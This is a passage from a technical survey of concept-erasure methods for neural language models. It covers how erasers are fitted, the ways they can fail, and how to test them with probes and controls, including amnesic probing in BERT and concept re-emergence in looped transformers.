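Across the two tokens, only coordinate 3 covaries with a token's own label. Because coordinates 2 and 3 also correlate with each other, LEACE sets coordinate 3 equal to coordinate 2. The first token becomes (0, Z₂, Z₂) and the second becomes (0, 0, 0). The second token no longer contains its own label, but the first still contains it, now in two coordinates, so an attention head in the next block can copy it back to the second token.

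A change in the kind of text can undo even the linear guarantee. Suppose S and Z were independent in the fitting data but agree three times out of four in new text. Coordinate 2, which both erasers leave alone, then predicts Z with 75% accuracy. The experiment itself can cause such a shift, because when a scrubbed model continues from text it generated, its input is no longer the kind of text used to fit the erasers.

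The guarantee doesn't cover subgroups of the fitting data either, such as the nurses in *Null It Out*. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* checks subgroups by training a separate linear probe for the concept within each class of the main task.

### Nonlinear erasers

The information LEACE leaves behind is nonlinear, so an obvious idea is to use a stronger eraser at each site. The most direct extension is QLEACE, from *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025). LEACE equalises the class means, and QLEACE also equalises the class covariances. Quirke and Belrose prove that no quadratic predictor can then beat a constant guess under a convex loss. More generally, if the classes agree in all moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N can do so. The relation Z = x₂x₃ in the running example is quadratic,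 so QLEACE is the right kind of eraser for it.

QLEACE, however, applies a different map to each class, so it needs the label of every input it edits and can't be used on unlabelled text. Unlike LEACE, an eraser that takes Z as an input can also add information about Z to the activations. When Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on data edited with QLEACE, some networks learned to recognise traces of the class-specific maps and ended up with a lower loss than on the original images, which the researchers call backfiring.

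A label-free variant, ALF-QLEACE, avoids backfiring by applying one projection to every input, but leaves some quadratic information in place. A third version adjusts the data points directly by gradient descent, so it produces no eraser for new inputs. Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable. Their experiments removed class information from training images rather than from the layers of a language model, but the need for labels would be the same there.

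Kernel methods are meant to handle a wider range of nonlinear relations. A kernel corresponds to a nonlinear map into a larger feature space, and early kernel erasers removed the concept linearly in that space. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops only probes that are linear in the same space. *LEACE* reports the same weakness, citing earlier work in which erasers fitted with one kernel did not work well against other kernels.

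Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a neural encoder to reduce HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence between the erased representation and the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the two are statistically independent. In practice, the encoder minimises an estimate of HSIC from a finite sample. The optimisation has no closed-form solution, and training is not guaranteed to reach zero.

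*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection called LEOPARD to try to match the distributions of the classes. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover, and in some configurations probe accuracy fell to nearly random. Standard LEOPARD had trouble removing strong linear signals unless the projection had a low rank, but a two-stage version did better.

Two papers from 2026 report larger gains, each for its own method. Avitan and colleagues, whose measurements of what LEACE leaves behind appeared in the previous section, propose MANCE, which trains a small network to predict the concept and then moves each activation to weaken that prediction. It restricts each move to directions in which nearby natural activations also vary, which does less damage to other information. The strongest version runs LEACE and a covariance step first.

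They compared methods while limiting how much an edit could lower accuracy on a second task, such as predicting profession while erasing gender. With a limit of three percentage points, a newly trained network predicted the erased concept more accurately than always guessing the most common class by an average of 18.6 points after LEACE, 4.0 after Obliviator and 0.0 after the strongest version of MANCE. The MANCE average covers the 37 of 39 combinations of model and concept in which that version stayed within the limit. The comparison with Obliviator is less certain because the paper gives the number of combinations in which Obliviator met the limit as 13 in one place and 39 in another.

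The advantage over LEACE is too large for such details to matter, but it was measured against only one kind of probe, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units. Avitan and colleagues state that these results are measurements under a fixed protocol and don't show that the concept is unrecoverable.

In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* claimed a better trade-off than Obliviator's. It trains an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns the activation x into a code and a decoder reconstructs x from the code and the concept label. Training penalises both reconstruction error and dependence between code and label, so the code should keep everything except the concept. On BERT representations of biographies, with gender accuracy at about 56% for each method, a classifier could predict profession with about 74% accuracy after erasure with the autoencoder, compared with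 about 61% for the version of Obliviator that uses profession labels and about 56% for the version that doesn't. The comparison did not include LEACE or MANCE.

The theory behind the autoencoder assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. Part of speech violates this assumption because it depends heavily on word identity. According to the paper, when a concept is entangled with other information, no method can erase the concept completely and preserve the other information perfectly.

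Both 2026 papers measured erasure on representations from a single place in a model. Scrubbing also requires putting the edited vector back into the model in a form the next layer can use. According to Avitan and colleagues, Obliviator's output may not have the original number of dimensions. The autoencoder's code is also in a different space from the activations. Decoding every code with the same fixed label would produce activations again, and in the ideal case they would contain no trace of the concept. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that repeatedly replacing whole hidden states while generating text can accumulate reconstruction error, even when only the final layer is edited. For generation it therefore adds a correction to the original state, which reduces toxic output but leaves the state's other traces of the concept in place.

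MANCE keeps the dimensions of the activations, so it could in principle replace LEACE in step 3 of Algorithm 1. But it needs a neighbour search and a local matrix decomposition for every activation in every round. With 12,000 examples per setting, this took about eight minutes for the gender concept on a single NVIDIA B200 processor, while LEACE took seconds. Belrose and colleagues scrubbed far more data, millions of tokens at every layer.

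The induction would also work for a nonlinear eraser, but only with the guarantee that eraser has on its own fitting data. If the guarantee is that one particular network could not predict the concept, the next layer may still recover it.

### What sequential fitting costs

Simultaneous fitting needs one pass through the unedited model and can update the statistics for every site as it processes the data. Algorithm 1 has to finish fitting one layer on the whole sample before it can run the next, so it stores every token's hidden states between layers. This took Belrose and colleagues up to 500 GB of memory or disk space.

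The alternative is to store nothing and run the text from the beginning again for each layer. Fitting at layer l then means running the l − 1 layers before it, so the whole procedure takes

0 + 1 + … + (ℓ − 1) = ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2

layer passes over the sample instead of ℓ − 1. The cost in computation grows with the square of the number of layers. A 32-layer model needs 496 layer passes rather than 31, or 16 times as many. Either way, a researcher pays this cost only during fitting.

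Each sequential eraser also depends on the ones before it. If a researcher changes one, by relabelling the data, moving it to another site or switching it off, all the later ones are out of date. Retraining any part of the model also makes the erasers after that part out of date. In the four-coordinate example, switching off the first eraser sends (Z, S, ZS, Z) to the second, which deletes coordinate 4 and leaves Z in coordinate 1. Measuring what each eraser contributes by leaving it out therefore requires refitting all the later erasers each time, which for 32 layers again comes to 496 fits.

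The procedure is also greedy. At each site, LEACE makes the smallest edit that removes the linear signal there, regardless of what later layers will do with the rest. Suppose every layer in the example has the same MLP. The first eraser deletes coordinate 1, the MLP writes Z into coordinate 4, the second eraser deletes it, the next MLP writes it again, and so on. Each deletion makes a mean squared change of 1.

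Deleting coordinate 3 along with coordinate 1 at the first site would require an edit of size 2. After that, the MLP would compute |S| − 1 = 0 and never write Z again. From the third site on, this would make the total edit smaller, and the model's output would also be free of the concept. LEACE leaves coordinate 3 unchanged because ZS has zero covariance with Z. However, the larger first edit would also destroy whatever else the model used ZS for. Weighing such choices requires joint fitting, which optimises the edits at all layers together.

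### Public code

EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work on LEACE, publishes a Python library called concept-erasure. Its documentation, in the copy at ecosyste.ms' *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, describes two main classes. `LeaceFitter` accumulates means and covariances batch by batch, so it doesn't need the whole sample in memory, and its memory use grows with d². `LeaceEraser` holds the finished eraser and needs only on the order of dk numbers for k classes. These classes are enough to implement the version of Algorithm 1 that recomputes instead of caching. For each layer, the program streams the text through the model with the earlier erasers on, updates a fitter, extracts the eraser and discards the fitter.

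The library's `concept_erasure.scrubbing` submodule scrubs whole models. It supports only LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, because the developers found that each model family needed its own implementation. In the documentation, they call this code "a bit messy" and say it will probably change. Anyone using a different architecture has to decide where to put the erasers and write the scrubbing loop.

DetoxAI's source code confirms that its LEACE routine, which uses the same library's `LeaceEraser`, fits its erasers simultaneously. The method `extract_activations` stores the activations of all the chosen layers before `apply_model_correction` fits the first eraser.

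A user could probably fit erasers sequentially with the toolkit by calling the two methods for one layer at a time, from first to last, so that the erasers already attached would be active during the next extraction. The extraction method uses cached activations by default, so the user would have to turn caching off to avoid fitting on old activations.

DetoxAI may also fit its erasers on too few examples. By default it uses at most 15,000, and it flattens a layer's whole output into one vector. In an image model, a layer with 64 channels and 14 × 14 positions gives vectors of 12,544 numbers, almost as many as there are examples. By the d/n estimate, an eraser fitted on so little data could satisfy the LEACE condition on its own sample and still leave much of the concept readable in new images, whatever the order of fitting.

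## What per-layer tests and end-to-end tests can show

Sequential and simultaneous fitting can both fail because of too little data, a misplaced eraser or a programming error, so a researcher still has to test the finished model. One test is to train a probe after each eraser and check whether the probe can still predict the concept. The result depends on which activations the probe is trained on, and the most convenient choice gives the wrong result for simultaneous fitting.

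### Four tests

A per-layer test checks whether a probe can read the concept at one place in the model. The model passes if the probe does no better than a constant guess on unseen text. An end-to-end test uses the output of the whole model with every eraser on.

| Test | Procedure | Meaning of a pass | Meaning of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-activation test | Switch on one eraser only; train and evaluate a new probe on its output | The eraser works in an otherwise unedited model | The eraser does not suit clean activations |
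| Old-probe test | Train a probe on clean activations before erasure; evaluate it in the scrubbed model | One earlier way of reading the concept no longer works | The concept survives and the old probe can still read it |
| New-probe test | Switch on all erasers; train and evaluate a new probe on scrubbed activations | Probes of this type cannot read the concept at this place | The concept survives or has returned |
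| Output test | Switch on all erasers; measure accuracy, loss, or how far the predictions depend on the label | Depends on the measure and the controls | Depends on the measure and the controls |

The three per-layer tests give different results for the second eraser in the four-coordinate example. The clean activation at layer 2 is (Z, S, ZS, Z). The old probe is a logistic regression trained on this clean activation. It gives coordinates 1 and 4 equal weight because they are identical, so its score is proportional to x₁ + x₄.

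| | Simultaneous fitting | Sequential fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-activation test | (0, S, ZS, 0): pass | (Z, S, ZS, 0): fail |
| Old-probe test | x₁ + x₄ = −Z/2 + Z/2 = 0: pass | x₁ + x₄ = 0: pass |
| New-probe test | x₄ − x₁ = Z: fail | (0, S, ZS, 0): pass |

The clean-activation test gives the wrong result for both procedures. Simultaneous fitting passes at both layers even though Z is perfectly readable when both erasers are applied. Sequential fitting fails because its second eraser was fitted to scrubbed activations but is tested on clean ones. Simultaneously fitted LEACE erasers pass almost by definition, since the LEACE guarantee holds for exactly the activations used in this test. The test can still detect misaligned labels or a sample that is too small.

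### Why an old probe can miss the concept

An old probe needs no retraining, and if it still predicts the concept, the concept has survived. If it no longer predicts the concept, that is much weaker evidence that the concept is gone. In the example, the surviving signal lies along (−1, 0, 0, 1), and the old probe misses it because it reads along (1, 0, 0, 1), at right angles to the signal. Other probes that are just as good on clean data would have given different results. In the scrubbed model, one that used only coordinate 4 would predict every label correctly, and one that used only coordinate 1 would get every label wrong.

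With LEACE this is no accident of the example. Take a concept with two values, and let w = Σ_XX⁻¹σ be the weights of a least-squares probe fitted on clean activations. The eraser fitted on the same sample multiplies each activation by P = I − σσᵀΣ_XX⁻¹ / (σᵀΣ_XX⁻¹σ), and therefore

wᵀP = σᵀΣ_XX⁻¹ − (σᵀΣ_XX⁻¹σ)(σᵀΣ_XX⁻¹) / (σᵀΣ_XX⁻¹σ) = 0.

After this eraser, the old probe outputs the same number for every input, however the upstream erasers change the activations, so a simultaneously fitted model can't fail the test there. A logistic-regression probe has nearly the same weakness when the two classes are roughly Gaussian with equal covariances, because it then points in nearly the same direction.

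Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, based an evaluation of erasers on probes of this kind. They studied causal probing, in which a researcher edits a property in a model's activations and observes how its behaviour changes. They score an edit on two measures, completeness and selectivity. For the removal of a property with k values, completeness is

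c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(p, u),

where p is the probe's predicted distribution over the values, u is the uniform distribution, and δ is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). Selectivity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how little a probe's predictions change for a property that the edit was supposed to leave alone. Their overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two.

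They edited the final layer of BERT as it filled the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The aim was to remove information about whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, while preserving the same information about the noun just before the gap ("keys").

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
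| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replacement with the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

RLACE optimises a projection against a linear classifier trained to predict the concept. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of their decision boundaries. Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a concept is far less reliable than replacing it.

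The completeness scores for removal are hard to interpret because the formula does not use the true label. With two values it reduces to 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is now the probability of one value, so a score of 0.33 means that the probe gave the likelier value a probability of about 83% on average. A probe that gave "singular" 83% for every erased activation would produce the same score, although its predictions would contain no information about the subject. Conversely, in the four-coordinate example, the old probe gives each value exactly 50%, so the simultaneously fitted eraser gets a perfect completeness of 1 even though a new probe can read Z without error.

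Canby and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so removing number information produces activations unlike any in the probe's training data. They think this probably explains the low scores. They also defend not training the probe on edited activations. They argue that the language model is frozen, so what matters is the information it already uses, and a new probe could learn to use information that the model doesn't use.

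That is a good reason not to treat a failed new-probe test as proof that the model uses the concept, but it doesn't make the old probe a good substitute for the model. An MLP has thousands of hidden units that read in different directions, and in the example a single unit reading coordinate 4 could pick up Z. New probes are better for checking whether the concept survives, but measuring the output tests more directly whether the frozen model uses it.

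### Where to put new probes, and which kind to train

A pass in the new-probe test applies only to one place in the model and one family of probes. In the repaired four-coordinate example, a linear probe fails after the second eraser but succeeds just before it. After each sequentially fitted eraser, a linear probe always fails on the sample used to fit that eraser. The test is therefore informative only on unseen text or at places with no eraser, such as the final residual stream.

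A small synthetic experiment shows how much the choice of probe family matters. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built autoencoders that compress 16 features into four hidden numbers and reconstruct the features from them. They first trained the output for one feature, B, to stay near zero while keeping the encoder fixed. A linear probe could still detect B in the hidden numbers, with an AUROC of 0.867 (0.5 is chance). They then trained only the other 15 outputs and let the encoder change. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.508, but a set of decision trees still reached 0.718.

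Adding noise at 10% of the hidden state's original size also reduced the trees' score to 0.506, so the surviving information was real but faint. Its survival counts as a failure if the concern is an adversary with access to the activations. It is weaker evidence about what the later layers use, since they might not be able to pick up such a faint signal.

### What a linear guarantee implies for classifiers built on it

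A model outputs a series of decisions, and a guarantee about linear probes only partly applies to them. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues considered the common case in which a developer erases gender from a representation, trains a profession classifier on the result, and assumes that its predictions contain no information about gender.

If the representation is linearly guarded, men and women get the same average score for each profession. Under the stronger condition that no linear classifier can predict gender by thresholding a score, the decisions of a classifier with two possible answers cannot reveal gender either, because guessing gender from those decisions also amounts to thresholding a linear score. Ravfogel and colleagues turn this into a bound for data with equally many men and women. If no linear classifier predicts gender with accuracy above ½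 + ε, the proportions of men and women who receive a given answer differ by at most 2ε, because guessing "woman" for everyone who receives that answer and "man" for everyone else has accuracy ½ plus half the difference.

LEACE does not guarantee this condition, because the condition concerns accuracy and LEACE's guarantee covers only convex losses. In the earlier example, a hand-set threshold was right in 95% of cases even though the class means were equal, so a two-way classifier that used that threshold would reveal the label almost completely. A researcher who wants to rely on the bound has to measure the accuracy of thresholded probes separately.

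With more than two answers there is no such protection, as the example with four quadrants showed. Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then trained a classifier to reveal gender through its choice among answers that had no fixed meaning. With four to eight possible answers, the choice revealed gender almost perfectly. But ordinary classifiers, trained only to distinguish between two professions, leaked far less. A language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens, so the two-answer result doesn't apply to it, but its output layer wasn't trained to recover the erased concept either.

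Refitting a classifier after erasure can increase the erased concept's remaining influence on its output. In the biography experiment from *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues also measured the gap in the profession classifier's accuracy between men and women in the same profession, taking the root mean square across professions. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased activations. Men and women can have equal average scores overall but unequal scores among nurses, and a refitted classifier can exploit such differences. The layers of a scrubbed language model stay frozen, so a fair test of its output does not retrain them.

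### Why a fall in performance is hard to interpret

The simplest output test compares the model's accuracy or loss before and after scrubbing. If performance falls, the model may have needed the concept, or the erasers may have damaged something else. If performance stays the same, the model may never have used the concept, or the erasers may have failed and the later layers still receive it.

Random controls address the first ambiguity. The researcher removes as many randomly chosen directions as the eraser did and measures performance again. Belrose and colleagues drew a new random subspace for each batch of text, deleted it at every layer, and averaged the losses. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) shows how much the control matters. In one setting, INLP reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 57% to 17%, but its random control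 reduced it to 9%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT needs the concept. LEACE does provide such evidence, even though it reduced accuracy only to 48%, because its control left accuracy at 57%.

One random draw is not enough because, according to *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), results with random directions vary so much that a single lucky draw can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. In the paper's tests on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with as few as three random directions kept could match that of the full model or be far below it.

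A control that erases the same number of random directions as the eraser may also be too weak. A random set of 17 directions out of 768 accounts for 2.2% of the activations' total variance on average, while the 17 directions that encode part of speech may account for much more. A control that changes the activations by the same mean squared amount as the eraser is a fairer comparison. Elazar and colleagues rejected another control, which assigns arbitrary labels to words and then erases those labels, as too destructive because it removes the model's ability to tell words apart, which is central to predicting text.

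Random controls don't account for features correlated with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use such features even when it could reach 100% accuracy without them. The proof concerns max-margin probes, which choose the boundary furthest from the nearest points. If a correlated feature helps separate those points, even if it separates no others better, giving it some weight widens the margin.

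An eraser built from this probe then damages the correlated feature. It can even make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose a classifier reads only a profession coordinate m and ignores a gender coordinate p, but the gender probe tilts 30 degrees towards m. Projecting out the probe's direction changes the profession coordinate to

m′ = 0.75m − 0.43p.

Two people with m = 0.5 but p = +1 and p = −1 now have profession coordinates of −0.06 and 0.81. If the classifier decides by the sign of this coordinate, it now gives them different answers, although it gave them the same one before the edit. In experiments on three text datasets and a synthetic one, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept. Every resulting classifier either used the concept or was worse at its main task.

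LEACE has a related effect, although it does not rely on a trained probe. If m and p are correlated and p is the label itself, LEACE subtracts a multiple of p from m. This equalises the average of m between the groups, but individuals from different groups who had the same value of m now have different values. Anyone testing the output for dependence therefore has to specify whether the test compares whole groups or individuals who are otherwise alike.

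### Measuring dependence instead of size

A small output can depend on a feature as strongly as a large one, so shrinking the output doesn't prove that the feature is gone. Samanta and colleagues trained some of their autoencoders with GELU, a smooth activation function, on the output layer. Suppression reduced the typical size of the output for feature B from 0.136 to 0.007, a factor of about 19. Yet the output still ranked inputs with B above inputs without it almost as well as before, with AUROC falling only from 0.853 to 0.851.

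A model can perform at chance level and still contain information that is easy to recover. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, suppression reduced the AUROC to 0.505 because most outputs were exactly zero. Restoring a single saved number, the output's bias, brought it back to 0.815. The encoder had stayed fixed, so the hidden state already contained the information before the bias was restored.

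Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the suppressed ReLU output with the absolute value of its input. The output became much larger, which looked like recovery, but its AUROC was 0.159. It responded more strongly to a different feature, which the encoder stored in the opposite direction, than to B. An output test therefore needs inputs without the concept as well as inputs with it. These models were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and training, rather than an eraser, suppressed the feature. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way, but these counterexamples are enough to rule out output size as a measure of erasure.

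Requiring a model's output to be completely independent of part of speech is too strict. The word after a determiner is usually a noun or an adjective, so a good model's next-word predictions will correlate with the current word's tag. Making them fully independent of the tag would mean losing everything it reveals about the next word. It is more useful to measure how much scrubbing reduces the dependence compared with a random control.

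### A minimal test protocol

The following steps apply to either order of fitting.

1. Divide the labelled text into three parts by document: one for fitting the erasers, one for training probes and one for evaluation. Splitting by token would put closely related activations on both sides.
2. Train a probe at each site in the unedited model and confirm that it can predict the concept. Canby and colleagues did this first, and their probe identified the subject's number in 99.4% of cases. If a probe fails even on the unedited model, its failure after scrubbing means nothing.
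3. Switch on all erasers and train a new linear probe after each one. Compare its cross-entropy with that of the best constant guess, and report accuracy too, since linear guardedness does not limit accuracy.
4. Do the same where there is no eraser, including the inputs of unedited attention and MLP parts and the final stream.
5. Train a small nonlinear probe at the same places and report it separately. It will often succeed after LEACE, which was never meant to stop it.
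6. Measure the loss of the scrubbed model, the unedited model and several random controls that match the erasers in number of directions, in size of edit and in location.
7. Train a classifier to predict the concept label from the model's output probabilities, and compare its performance on the scrubbed model with its performance on the random controls.
8. To attribute a difference to the order of fitting, repeat steps 3 to 7 for both orders with the same text, sites and type of eraser.

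## Experiments that erase at one layer and probe the later ones

The simplest experiment for detecting whether an erased concept returns uses one eraser. A researcher applies it at layer i, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and trains a new probe at every later layer. Because nothing upstream has changed, the eraser acts on the same kind of activations it was fitted on. If a later probe still detects the concept, the information must therefore have passed layer i in a form the eraser doesn't remove, in another token, or along a path around the erasure site, and the cause can't be an out-of-date eraser.

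### The recovery matrix of amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues ran this experiment on the 12-layer BERT base. They call their general method amnesic probing, which means removing a property from a model's representations and observing what changes. For each layer i, they fitted INLP to the activations there, applied the projection, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They ran INLP until its last classifier scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then trained a new probe at each later layer. The results form a matrix with a row for each erased layer and a column for each probed layer.

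They built this matrix for four properties: coarse part of speech (12 tags), named entities, phrase beginnings, and phrase ends. They left out fine-grained part of speech and syntactic dependencies because INLP deletes too many dimensions when removing them. At BERT's final layer, it deleted 585 and 738 of the 768 dimensions, respectively.

With ordinary text, later probes could again predict part of speech well after an early erasure. When Elazar and colleagues erased it at any of the first seven layers, later probes scored 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points below their normal accuracy. Normal accuracy was above 80% at every layer, so the later probes still got at least 67% of tags right, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. Erasing part of speech in the upper layers lowered later probes' accuracy far more, by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

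After an erasure at layer 2, the model has ten layers left in which to rebuild the concept, but after one at layer 10 it has only two. The weaker recovery in the upper half could therefore be due to the smaller number of remaining layers rather than to how those layers store part of speech. The same experiment with masked text shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

### Why masking changes the result

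BERT learned by predicting words that had been replaced by a mask token. In the masked version of the experiment, Elazar and colleagues masked each word in turn and used the activation at its position. With ordinary text, the word itself enters the model at that position, so a later layer can compute its tag from whatever word information INLP has left. Masked positions all start from the same mask vector, so information about the missing word's tag can come only from the surrounding words, through attention.

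With masked text, recovery was much weaker after erasures in the lower layers than in the upper ones, the reverse of the pattern for ordinary text. After an erasure at layer 2, probes at all later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy. The lowest of these scores is about one percentage point better than always guessing the most common tag, even though the model had up to ten layers to recover.

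Elazar and colleagues offer no explanation and call for more research. Perhaps BERT collects most of its grammatical clues about a hidden word in the first few layers and cannot recover them later. But INLP also deletes much besides the concept, and the matrix compares the edited model with an unedited one, not with one that has lost the same number of random directions. General damage at layer 2 could therefore explain part of the result. The other three properties do not show which explanation is right. With masked text, named entities were also harder to recover after early erasures, but the beginnings of phrases were harder to recover after late ones, and the ends of phrases after both.

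The experiment also left BERT's special tokens unedited. These tokens mark the start of a text and the boundaries between its segments. Elazar and colleagues had not included them in the data for INLP, so they did not apply the projection to them. Attention at any later layer can copy information from these tokens' vectors. This route seems unlikely to carry much part-of-speech information, because a handful of vectors would have to hold a separate tag for every word in the text. It would matter more for a property that a whole text shares, such as its topic. Repeating the experiment with an eraser on the special tokens as well would measure how much information passes through them.

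### What happens to word prediction

Elazar and colleagues also measured how well BERT predicted words after each one-layer erasure, compared with a control that removed the same number of random directions. With ordinary text, erasing part of speech reduced accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 percentage points. With masked text, the reduction was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. This largely matches the recovery matrix, in which later probes recovered least after erasures in the upper layers for ordinary text and in the lower layers for masked text. Layer 12 is the last layer, so no later layer can recover what was erased there.

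The errors look like those of a model that has lost grammatical information. After erasure at the final layer, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on masked determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Where it had predicted "and" or "of", it now produced words such as "rotate" and "say".

Belrose and colleagues repeated the one-layer erasures on ordinary text with LEACE and, for comparison, with 20 rounds of INLP. LEACE changed word prediction only mildly up to layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's effect peaked at layer 6, whereas Elazar and colleagues had found its peak at layer 11. The two studies used different tag sets (18 tags and 12) and different stopping rules for INLP, and Elazar and colleagues plotted the difference from the random control. Any of these differences in method could have moved the peak. INLP removed hundreds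 of dimensions, and Belrose and colleagues think this makes it difficult to attribute its effect to the concept.

They infer from the LEACE curve that part of speech influences BERT's predictions mainly at layer 11. But BERT may use part of speech throughout and, when it is erased early, recover it before the output. The matrix for ordinary text shows that such recovery happens, at least after INLP. Word-prediction scores alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Recovery doesn't explain everything, though, because in the original study the effect was smaller at the final layer, where recovery is impossible (28 points below the random control), than at layer 11 (41 points below).

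*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* revisited the final-layer experiment in 2025, comparing INLP with LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection takes the difference between each class's mean and the mean of all the other classes, and projects out the resulting directions, one per class. No transformer layer follows the erasure, so these scores measure how much the model's performance suffers when it loses part-of-speech information and can't rebuild it. Scores for the random control are in brackets.

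| Coarse part of speech erased with | Word prediction, ordinary text | Word prediction, masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1% | 57.0% |
| INLP, original study | 61.9% (89.7%) | 33.3% (54.6%) |
| INLP, repeated | 73.0% (90.2%) | 33.3% (54.3%) |
| Mean projection | 86.9% (94.1%) | 48.6% (56.9%) |
| LEACE | 90.2% (94.0%) | 50.4% (56.7%) |

LEACE reduced accuracy by 4 points more than its control with ordinary text and 6 points more with masked text. For INLP, the gaps ranged from 17 to 28 points. Most of INLP's apparent effect therefore came from something other than removing the linear part-of-speech information that LEACE removes. INLP either damaged neighbouring information or removed further cues to the tag. The paper reports single runs, but the difference between the methods is large in both settings.

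A second check supports the same conclusion. The researchers appended the correct label to each erased vector and trained a new output layer. For syntactic dependencies in ordinary text, accuracy reached 96.6% after LEACE but only 87.1% after INLP, so INLP had destroyed information that the label could not replace.

This makes the recovery matrix harder to interpret, because Elazar and colleagues built it with INLP. INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions, and may also delete information that later layers would have used to rebuild the tag. If so, part of speech returns more readily than the matrix shows, and a matrix built with LEACE would show more recovery. Neither repetition included probes at later layers, so neither tests this prediction.

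### Models that run the same layers several times

Looped transformers pass their activations through the same block of layers repeatedly, which gives them several chances to recompute a concept. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two such models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. One of them, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times and was trained so that the state at the end of every loop can be read as a prediction of the next word.

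Their edits do not use concept labels. To find the direction for a word at some layer, they estimate a matrix J, the average linear effect of a small change at that layer on the state at the end of the loop. If u is the vector the model uses to score the word as an output, the direction and the edit are

d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖ and h → h − (h · d)d.

This removes one direction from the activation h without any guarantee that a linear probe will fail afterwards.

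Wang and Reid took 42 questions that Ouro answered correctly and deleted the direction for the concept each question was about. All 42 answers stayed correct when they deleted it only in loop 2, but 71% did when they deleted it in loops 2, 3 and 4. Deleting the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer.

When Wang and Reid instead removed the ten word directions that best reconstructed the activation at each layer and token in loop 2, only 6 of the 42 answers survived. Removing ten random word directions left 87% to 97% of answers intact across the models they tested, so the number of directions alone does not explain the damage. They conclude that the later loops can restore a single deleted direction but not the wider subspace. However, the ten directions may have covered several concepts the answer depended on, so the result doesn't show that erasing one concept more thoroughly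 would have lasted.

In another experiment, they tracked the recovery loop by loop. They replaced a concept with a different one, such as one country with another, instead of deleting it, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing the concept in loops 2 to 4 changed 38% of answers, and replacing it in loop 2 alone changed 21%. When the replacement in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 among the model's candidate words at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place.

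The experiments on the second model, Huginn-0125, also show how erased content returns. Huginn applies a four-layer core 16 times and feeds in an encoding of the original input at every pass. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions in the final stretch of passes, none of 28 answers survived, but 27 survived the same edit one stretch earlier. They then cut off the input encoding from the eighth pass on, without editing the state. The correct answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. The state holds its content for only about two passes, so Huginn has to keep recomputing it from the input. Erasing a concept from the state alone therefore leaves its source untouched, much as an eraser on a block's normalised input leaves the residual stream untouched.

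An ordinary transformer has no second pass through the same weights, so it may rebuild concepts less readily than these models do.

### Returned information and self-repair

If a model gives the same answer after erasure, that is weaker evidence of re-emergence than a probe finding the erased concept at a later layer. Interpretability researchers call it self-repair when they disable one part of a network and other parts make up for the lost behaviour. Self-repair can preserve the output without re-emergence, which is the return of the erased concept in later activations, and the reverse is also possible.

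Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a researcher erases "France" at one layer. A later layer might recompute "France" from the name of the tower and then look up its capital, so that re-emergence also restores the correct answer. Alternatively, a later attention head might link the tower directly to Paris, and the model would answer correctly without restoring "France". "France" can also re-emerge at a late layer, where a probe easily detects it, while the answer is still wrong because the layers that look up capitals have already run.

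The loop-2 deletions in Ouro can't separate the first two cases because Wang and Reid scored them by whether the answer survived. Their replacement experiment comes closer because they tracked the original answer through the later loops, but they didn't track the concept the answer depends on. The recovery matrix, by contrast, shows that part of speech is readable again in BERT's later layers, but not that those layers use it.

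If the concept has returned after scrubbing, the erasers have failed. If the model produces the same output another way, the erasers may have worked perfectly, and the researcher has learned that the model can produce it without the concept. Researchers can tell these cases apart by probing the later layers for the concept and measuring the output in the same run.

### Ablation at the handoff layer

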